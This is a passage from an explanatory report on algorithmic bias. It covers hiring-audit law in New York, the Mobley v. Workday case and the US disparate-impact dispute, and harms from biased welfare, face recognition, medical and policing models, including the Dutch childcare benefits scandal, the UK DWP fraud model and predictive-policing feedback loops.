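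Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and colleagues, who looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from only 5%. In 96% of those audits, the reported impact ratios were above 0.80. The other 95% of employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The high ratios also don't show that most tools are fair, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to abandon the tool or withhold the audit.

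The city did little to find out which explanation was right. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, in December 2025 called the city's enforcement over the two years to June 2025 "ineffective". The comptroller found that complaints had gone to the wrong place and that officials had reviewed published audits only superficially. The city department responsible agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, but fines don't deter anyone if officials don't find the violations.

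An employer can also comply without learning much about its own hiring. The city's rules let an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose a vendor's combined data include 100,000 applicants from each of two groups, including 1,000 from each group who applied to one employer. That employer selected 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.60. The other employers selected 50% and 48%. The combined ratio is 0.96, and every employer in the pool can publish it. Combining data can also hide large gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

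Pooling can help when a small employer has too few applicants for a reliable test, but a pooled audit can't show that the employer's own hiring is fair. Galdón-Clavell reports that Gerchick and colleagues, who studied 116 published audits in 2025, called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

### Why an audit can lapse

An audit describes a system at one moment, and an employer can change the result without changing the model. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another score above 0.60, but only 20% and 12% score above 0.80. With a threshold of 0.60, the impact ratio is 0.83. If the employer raises the threshold to 0.80 because many more people apply, the ratio falls to 0.60.

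Results can also drift without any deliberate change. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to correct it. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, but that alone would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points. An audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the gap in the other.

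Vendors also replace their models. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take several months, and the owner may need to update the model before the audit ends. An earlier proposal was to require the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the auditor's test cases. But with enough test cases to prevent cheating, the new model would have to be almost identical to the old one.

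Ajarra and Basu suggest that the owner tell the auditor which kinds of model it might use next. The auditor then looks for models of those kinds that have the same gap in selection rates as the audited model, and the owner can switch to one of them. This works only if the owner discloses its plans and future applicants resemble those in the audit. Owners can also make a system behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use.

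### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs, and that some of the rejections arrived within minutes. He is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, and he alleges that the company's screening tools discriminate on all three grounds. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. So far, courts have ruled on which claims can proceed and who can join them.

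In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to proceed, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she also let a claim proceed that the software treats gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at protected traits. Software that works this way could still be biased through proxies, though the allegations don't prove that Workday's is.

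On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and choose whether to switch on the disputed features. It says there is no evidence that these features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the case did not include it.

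These are one side's arguments, but they show how missing records can weaken a claim whether or not it is true. An applicant can't tell from a rejection whether a model scored her, and without ages nobody can compare older applicants with younger ones. Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence whether employers had enabled a disputed feature, as 112 had, or had not, as was true of nearly 500. This is weak evidence, since most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing. A useful test would be to compare rejection rates by age at both sets of employers. Judge Lin will hear both sides' requests on 9 March 2027.

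### The dispute over disparate impact

The US government now argues that the usual way of looking for disparate impact is unconstitutional. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026).

The lawyers reason that almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than another. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test has such an effect must prove that the test is valid, and one common kind of proof has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. Employers can avoid this expense by making their hiring rates match across groups, which means taking race into account. The lawyers conclude that the government is pressuring employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practice.

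Their main example is the 2009 Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so candidates who had earned promotions didn't get them.

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. Employers would only need to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Claimants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative exists. If an AI screener had a plausible connection to the job, an employer could then defend it without showing that it predicts performance.

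Former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a reply on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their argument that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say that the government offers no evidence that the rules push employers into race-based decisions, and that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal reasons employers have to check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

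Burrows adds that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, and protects every race and both sexes. She gives the example of a trucking company that used a test to reject women, many of whom had already done this kind of work successfully. The company could not show that the test was related to the job, and the EEOC obtained relief for the women in 2021. A search for deliberate prejudice might have missed that test.

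*Ricci* supports the government's claim that fear of a lawsuit can lead an employer to act on race. But the law already limited such reactions. The firefighters won because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. One city's decision also can't show how often employers act on race for this reason.

The deeper disagreement is about what an employer may do after it finds a gap. In 1991, Congress banned separate pass marks by race. An employer could still look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap and apply it to everyone. Burrows praises the law for prompting changes of this kind, such as replacing arbitrary height and weight limits with criteria that fit the job. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that accepts this view has a reason not to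 measure the gap, because any change it makes afterwards could look racially motivated.

### The law in December 2026

The opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts, as Husch Blackwell points out, and applicants can still sue. It also expressly does not address age discrimination, so its argument does not apply to the age claim in *Mobley*. Its main effect is on federal enforcement, which was already declining. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact low priority, and Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reports that the EEOC has stopped enforcing such claims. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Without the EEOC, applicants have to do more of the work of finding bias, though they have the least access to evidence.

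Some states have moved the other way. Mills reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. In Connecticut, since October 2026, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. The state's civil rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also disclose more about the tools they use. Colorado replaced its own AI law in May 2026, before it had been tested in practice.

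The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and will require risk management, human oversight and continued monitoring after release. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Developers will then have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Galdón-Clavell notes that the organisations that use the systems will still hold much of the necessary information, including who applied and whom they shortlisted.

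## How a biased prediction harms the person it is about

When neither an audit nor a court corrects a biased prediction, the person it is about bears the loss. How much they are harmed depends on their circumstances as well as on the model. Suppose the call-centre employer's model scores every woman 0.04 too low. The applicant who got 0.58 should have got 0.62, which would have got her an interview. If the employer hires one in four of the people it interviews, the error deprives her of roughly a one-in-four chance of the job. Losing that chance may harm her much more if she is behind on her rent than if she has another offer.

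### Four kinds of harm

| Harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial | The model underrates someone who qualifies | A lender refuses a borrower who would have repaid |
| Wrongful suspicion | The model flags someone who has done nothing wrong | A welfare agency investigates an honest claimant |
| Missed need | The model overlooks someone who needs help | A hospital leaves a very sick patient out of a care programme |
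| Worse service | The system makes more mistakes for some users | Dictation software garbles what a speaker said |

Some of these harms are harder than others for the person affected to recognize. A claimant whose payments stop notices at once. A borrower knows that the lender refused her, but not whether the refusal was a mistake. The sick Black patients whom the cost-predicting health model ranked too low had no reason to suspect that anyone had made a decision about them. Someone whose dictation software fails can see the errors but may blame the microphone.

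In most of these cases, the person has to prove that the prediction was wrong. An agency can stop a payment because of a predicted probability, but the claimant may need bank statements, contracts and receipts from several years ago to get the money back. Someone who can't find these papers can lose the money even though the model was wrong.

### How many innocent people a fraud check flags

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to screen two groups of 50,000 claimants each for fraud. In each group, 2% of claims are fraudulent, and the model catches 80% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of honest claims in one group and 10% in the other.

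| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Honest claims | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 2,450 (5%) | 4,900 (10%) |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 75% | 86% |

In both groups, most of the people the model flags are innocent, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. The bias leads the model to flag another 2,450 innocent people in group B.

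The agency decides what happens to them. If it keeps paying while it checks, most of them lose an afternoon finding documents. If it stops paying until they prove their case, and one in ten can't, then 245 honest people in group A and 490 in group B lose their benefits. Correcting the model's bias would let 245 of these 735 people keep their benefits. If the agency instead kept paying people until it had evidence of fraud, all 735 could keep them, even with the biased model, though the agency would also pay some fraudulent claims for longer.

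### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known case of wrongful suspicion combined a biased model with a harsh policy. The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, the tax office used a risk classification model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and that the staff reviewing a flagged application were not told why it had scored high. For part of the time it was in use, the model took into account whether the parent was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020.

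The model selected files, but the harm came from officials and the rules they applied. The benefits agency, Toeslagen, now admits in its *Compensation scheme* that it assumed from the start that parents were probably not entitled to the money, and gave them little or no chance to show otherwise. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of very small mistakes. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not document €200 of her own contribution might owe the full €12,000. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, she could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Appealing rarely helped, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until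 October 2019.

According to DutchNews.nl, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019, and admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The resulting debts may not have caused all of these removals, since some of the families might have lost their children anyway. To find out how many they did cause, researchers would need to compare these families with similar ones that had no such debts.

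The tax office began making wrongful demands years before it had the model, and staff also opened investigations on their own initiative, including into all the customers of a suspected childminding agency. News reports often blame the algorithm, however. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024), for example, attributes the false accusations to an algorithm meant to catch cheats. If the tax office had asked parents to repay only what they could not justify, a false flag would have cost most of them a small sum or nothing. The model still mattered, because it helped decide which parents faced demands for more than that, and it made non-citizens more likely to be among them. It is much harder to establish how many of the parents it selected would otherwise have escaped these demands, because compensation does not depend on how the tax office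 first came to suspect someone.

### Compensation and the burden of proof

More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and officials had assessed nearly all of them by the end of 2025, according to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. In written answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate, the government reported an average payment of about €40,400 and a total of just over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recipients. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum. The government had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of debts by early 2024, most of it related to the scandal.

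The compensation scheme largely reversed the burden of proof. Parents qualified for the €30,000 by passing a quick first check, which 33,335 people had done by January 2024 (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Their cases then got a full review. Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme* says that anyone whose review produces a lower figure can keep the whole €30,000.

This generosity seems to have led to errors in the other direction. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which spoke to seven people closely involved and saw internal emails and memos. NRC concluded that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not really victims, and that the finance ministry paid them despite warnings from officials. If that is right, nearly half of the recipients should not have been paid. The state secretary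 accepted that the reports had rightly raised questions in a July letter to parliament, Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The number of people compensated is therefore a poor measure of how many the scandal harmed.

Parents who wanted more than the standard payment still had to fight for it. According to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024), the agency had received about 12,000 objections by early September 2024 and had settled only 3,600. The agency then proposed one-off payments of €5,000, which angered parents and lawyers.

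### Rotterdam's model and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes the model and its training data, which journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Wired obtained. The model used 315 details about each person, including age, sex, skill in Dutch and caseworkers' comments, and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. The journalists changed the details of hypothetical recipients and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score.

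People with high scores could face demands for bank records and visits to their homes. The journalists' tests show that the model scored some groups as riskier. They don't show how many honest people lost benefits as a result, because that also depended on what the investigators found and how they applied the rules. Rotterdam stopped using the model after the city's audit office warned that it could be biased.

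Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that deserved a closer look. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project. The city used only 15 details about each applicant and left out sex, nationality and age. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and the council objected to the whole idea.

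The first version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training, which greatly reduced the gap on the historical data. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also recommended more investigations than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed one, so the city abandoned it.

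The pilot was too small and too short to show why the bias changed direction. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old files, or the new weights may have corrected one gap by creating another. But Amsterdam found the problem early because it tested the model on real applications before adopting it, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years.

### Fraud checks on British benefit claims

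The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar check today. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. A model scores these requests for the risk of fraud, and staff review those with high scores. DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model flagged people in different groups and how often those flags were "correct", meaning that staff then refused the advance. The figures cover the year to March 2025.

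| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

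The evidence of a fault is strongest for older claimants. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 far more often than those aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of those flags were wrong. As a result, the older group were more than 2.8 times as likely to be flagged by mistake. If 30% of flags in the younger group were correct, for example, they would be about 3.3 times as likely.

The result for non-UK nationals resembles the COMPAS dispute. Flags were about equally reliable for both groups, as Northpointe said of its scores, but honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to face a check. This could happen without any error by the model if more of the requests from non-UK nationals were fraudulent. It could also happen if staff refused non-UK nationals too readily, because a flag counts as correct when staff refuse the request. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about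 their circumstances, so a high rate of flags for a group does not mean that its real members commit more fraud.

In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, says it saw classified evidence and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This finding is compatible with the gap, because other details can act as proxies for nationality. The IMA also concluded that the EU citizens it protects faced no greater risk of disadvantage from the model.

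DWP reviewers see neither the model's score nor whether it flagged the case, and they also receive some low-risk requests, so they can't simply copy the model. Among flagged requests that staff approved, the median delay was one day. For most honest claimants, this is a much smaller harm than the Dutch parents suffered. But the median doesn't show the longest delays, and it excludes honest people whom staff wrongly refused. The NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, notes in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the groups the model flagged too often were also more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence.

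The department still publishes only how groups compare, not the share of flags that were correct, so outsiders can't work out how many honest people it checks. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that over three years staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. If a quarter of flags were correct, as in group A of the earlier example, the department would have checked 21,000 honest claimants to find those 7,000. The department says the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random checks.

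DWP could not measure most kinds of bias either. It tested only for age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its questions about other protected characteristics. Trendall also found that the department had withheld details in 17 fields of its public record of the model, on the grounds that they could help fraudsters. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. Presumably the department does not count a check on an advance as a fraud investigation.

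DWP is also testing a model that would help choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025. These reviews concern a household's regular income, so a wrong decision could cost the household much more than a late advance would.

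### Arrests after a face recognition match

People wrongly suspected by the police can end up in jail. Officers submit a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, to software that searches a database for similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, every face the software returns belongs to an innocent person. Larger databases produce more false matches. At a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, the rate NIST uses to compare algorithms, a search of one million photographs would return about 30 wrong people.

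Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after software matched her to a suspect in bank fraud cases in Maryland. The authorities relied on the match without properly checking it, according to OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026). ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that she lost her job because of the arrest and left jail with no phone or money. It also lists at least thirteen other known cases in the United States. By June 2026 the known total was fifteen. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes the fifteenth, that of Robert Dillon.

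The true number is probably higher. The AI Incident Database notes that some police departments have not told defendants that face recognition played a part in their arrest, and a defendant can't challenge a match she doesn't know about. Police also make a very large number of searches, and nobody can calculate an error rate from the known mistakes alone.

Police often treat a witness as independent confirmation of a facial recognition match. In Dillon's case, two witnesses picked his photograph from a group of similar ones, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. In a similar Florida case, a hotel employee identified a man named Burgess from a line-up that included his decades-old mugshot. Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* reports that prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

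Face recognition software chooses people because they look like the culprit. If a witness guessed at random among six photographs, an innocent man would have a one-in-six chance of being picked. If he is in the line-up because the software chose him as the closest match among a million faces, his chance is much higher, even if the witness is honest and careful. If the witness picks him, the line-up partly repeats the software's mistake.

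Many police forces have rules against relying on a facial recognition match alone. Orlando's policy treats a match only as an investigative lead, and Jacksonville's sheriff told reporters that a match by itself could not justify an arrest. Detroit went further after three wrongful arrests. Under a 2024 settlement, its officers can't arrest someone solely because of a match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Detroit's searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches should reduce wrongful arrests, but the drop does not show whether the rate of mistakes per search has fallen.

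Most of the people wrongly arrested were Black, though Dillon is white. This could be because the algorithms make more errors on Black faces, because police search for Black suspects more often, or because police databases contain more photographs of Black people. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these causes. Biometric Update points out that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests, and blames police bias and poor procedure. Better algorithms would help, but officers may use older ones, and blurred security camera images are harder to match than the photographs in most tests. In each of these cases, police could also have prevented the arrest by checking where the person was at the time of the crime.

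### Skin cancers that programs miss

When a program misses an illness, nobody may complain for years, whereas a false alarm usually affects someone who can complain. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested programs that judge whether a photograph shows skin cancer. They used 656 photographs of skin conditions that doctors had diagnosed from tissue samples, so the diagnoses did not depend on anyone's impression of the photograph. The photographs included about 50 cancers on the lightest skin tones and about 50 on the darkest.

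| Program | Cancers missed, light skin | Cancers missed, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 31% | 77% |
| ModelDerm | 59% | 88% |

When the researchers trained the programs further on photographs of varied skin tones, the gap between light and dark skin closed. This is unusually good causal evidence that a lack of suitable training images largely caused the gap. But the researchers tested the programs on stored photographs, and no patient's treatment depended on the results, so the rates of missed cancers don't measure harm in a clinic.

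Harm in a clinic would also depend on the doctor. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues asked 389 skin specialists and 459 general doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without help, both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The researchers offered them suggestions from a system designed to work equally well on light and dark skin. It raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but the general doctors improved more on light skin, which widened the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin. A general doctor's patient with dark skin would have benefited from the system, but less than one with light skin.

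The two programs in the table are old, and developers have since built far more capable ones. But newer systems can still have such gaps, as in the 2025 X-ray study described earlier.

### Speech recognition that works worse for some speakers

People who can't rely on speech recognition get less from phones, court transcripts and medical notes, even though the software makes no decisions about them. Researchers measure its mistakes by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or invents, divided by the number of words the person said. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

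The programs were useless more often than the average suggests. They got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the clips from Black speakers, and in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. The researchers also compared identical short phrases spoken by both groups and found an equally large gap, so differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain it. The programs were worse at recognising how the Black speakers pronounced the same words, probably because they had been trained on too few recordings of such speech.

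Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but newer systems make a different kind of error. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. This happened more often for speakers with aphasia, apparently because their speech has longer pauses. A doctor reading such a transcript would see a fluent sentence with nothing to mark it as false. The test used the version available in 2023 and did not compare dialects, so it can't show whether the racial gap has closed.

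In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel, Devireddy and colleagues (2023) had 108 Black and white participants use a voice assistant that made either few or many mistakes. Black participants who encountered many mistakes felt more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and were in a worse mood than Black participants who encountered few. White participants showed no such pattern. Since the experimenters controlled the number of mistakes, the mistakes probably caused the difference. The study measured participants right after a single session, so it can't show whether the feelings last or lead people to stop using such services.

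## How harm grows through feedback and repeated decisions

A biased prediction can cause harm long after someone acts on it. When police patrol a district because a program forecasts crime there, they find offences they would otherwise have missed, and those offences go into the records used to make the next forecast. Researchers call this a feedback loop, because the model's predictions change the data later used to train or test it.

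### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Every day a program predicts more crime in the district with the higher count, and police send their only patrol there. The patrol records one offence a day wherever it goes, so after 100 days the count is 111 to 10. One district now has about eleven times as much recorded crime as the other. The forecasts also look accurate, because the patrol found an offence every day in the district the program chose and nobody was looking in the other one.

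Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a milder rule, under which a district's chance of being patrolled equals its share of recorded offences. They modelled the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball at random and patrol the matching district. If they find an offence, they put the ball back with another of the same colour.

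When the districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck in the early draws. With starting counts of 11 and 10, the first district's share would settle between 32% and 73% in 19 cities out of 20. Both districts keep getting patrols, but the police never learn that the right share is 50%.

If one of two districts has even slightly more crime, its share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, patrols have a 10% chance of finding an offence in one district and an 11% chance in the other. With rates that close, police would have to record billions of offences before the patrols were split even ten to one.

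The split becomes lopsided much sooner if the program discards old records, as many do. The researchers simulated this with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. If patrols had been assigned in proportion to drug use, 57% would have gone to the first area. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all the simulated patrols were going there.

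Calls from the public weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the program gives reported and discovered offences equal weight, the first area's long-run share is 60% under the researchers' formula, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the program itself unchanged. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police should withhold from the program a random 90% of the offences that patrols discover there, and a random 10% of those they discover in the other district. Suppose 100 patrols each find one offence, 90 in the first district and 10 in the second. The program would then receive about nine offences from each district, which correctly suggests equal crime. In simulations with the algorithm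 of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, the corrected forecasts varied considerably but stayed around the right split.

The correction works only if both districts get some patrols. If police always patrolled the district with the higher count, they would leave every offence they found out of the records, and the count would stay at 11 to 10. The correction also depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search twice as many people per patrol in one district, the corrected records will still overstate that district's crime.

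### Evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income parts of the city as elsewhere. But when they combined a national health survey with a simulated population of Oakland, they estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. They also calculated where the algorithm would have sent police on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

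That disparity was already in the records, so it did not depend on a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those offences to the data used for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest widened.

This shows what the algorithm could do with such data, but not what happened in a city that used it. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the study used no actual PredPol predictions and that the 20% was an assumption. Critics also objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so records of them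 probably depend more on patrols than burglary records do.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides some field evidence. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps marking twenty small areas to patrol. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a crime analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the marked areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on those days.

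The trial is evidence against the claim that this kind of software makes arrests more racially skewed than human planning does. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, but the random assignment makes the comparison harder to dismiss. The trial could not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. It was also not a good test for feedback, because the two kinds of map alternated, so offences found on days when police used the algorithm's map could have influenced both kinds.

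The Los Angeles algorithm also used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. In the urn model, reports from the public keep the loop weak, so the trial and the Oakland simulation don't contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results might be worse for a program that used arrests, or offences that police have more discretion to pursue.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

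Patrols change which offences police record, but a prediction can also change the outcome itself. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

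Suppose the numbers are as follows.

| Patients | Survive six months with radiotherapy | Survive six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 58 |

When everyone got radiotherapy, 100 of the 200 patients survived. The model correctly predicts a 60% chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for the rest, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%. Those with slow-growing tumours still get radiotherapy, which barely helps them. The rest lose a treatment that doubled their chance of survival, and the total number of survivors falls to 80.

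The model now looks better by a common measure. Its AUC, which reflects how well it separates survivors from patients who died, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the 20 additional deaths all occur in the group with the worse prediction.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a model can harm patients without its AUC falling. They assume that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, that the model sorts patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients does not change. If doctors now treat only the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment makes neither group worse off, the AUC can't fall. The model does harm if doctors used to treat everyone and the treatment would have helped the group that no longer gets it. Both results hold however accurate the model was on past patients.

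A rising AUC doesn't prove harm either. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, treating only the patients with slow-growing tumours would also have raised the AUC, but it would have saved two lives. The AUC can also fall because a model is useful. When doctors give medicine to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one, so the predictions look less accurate.

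Calibration is more informative. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. The researchers prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Poor calibration is therefore a sign that outcomes have changed, for better or worse. Retraining the model would make matters worse, because the new model would predict 20%, which is correct for untreated patients, and the hospital would have even less reason to treat them.

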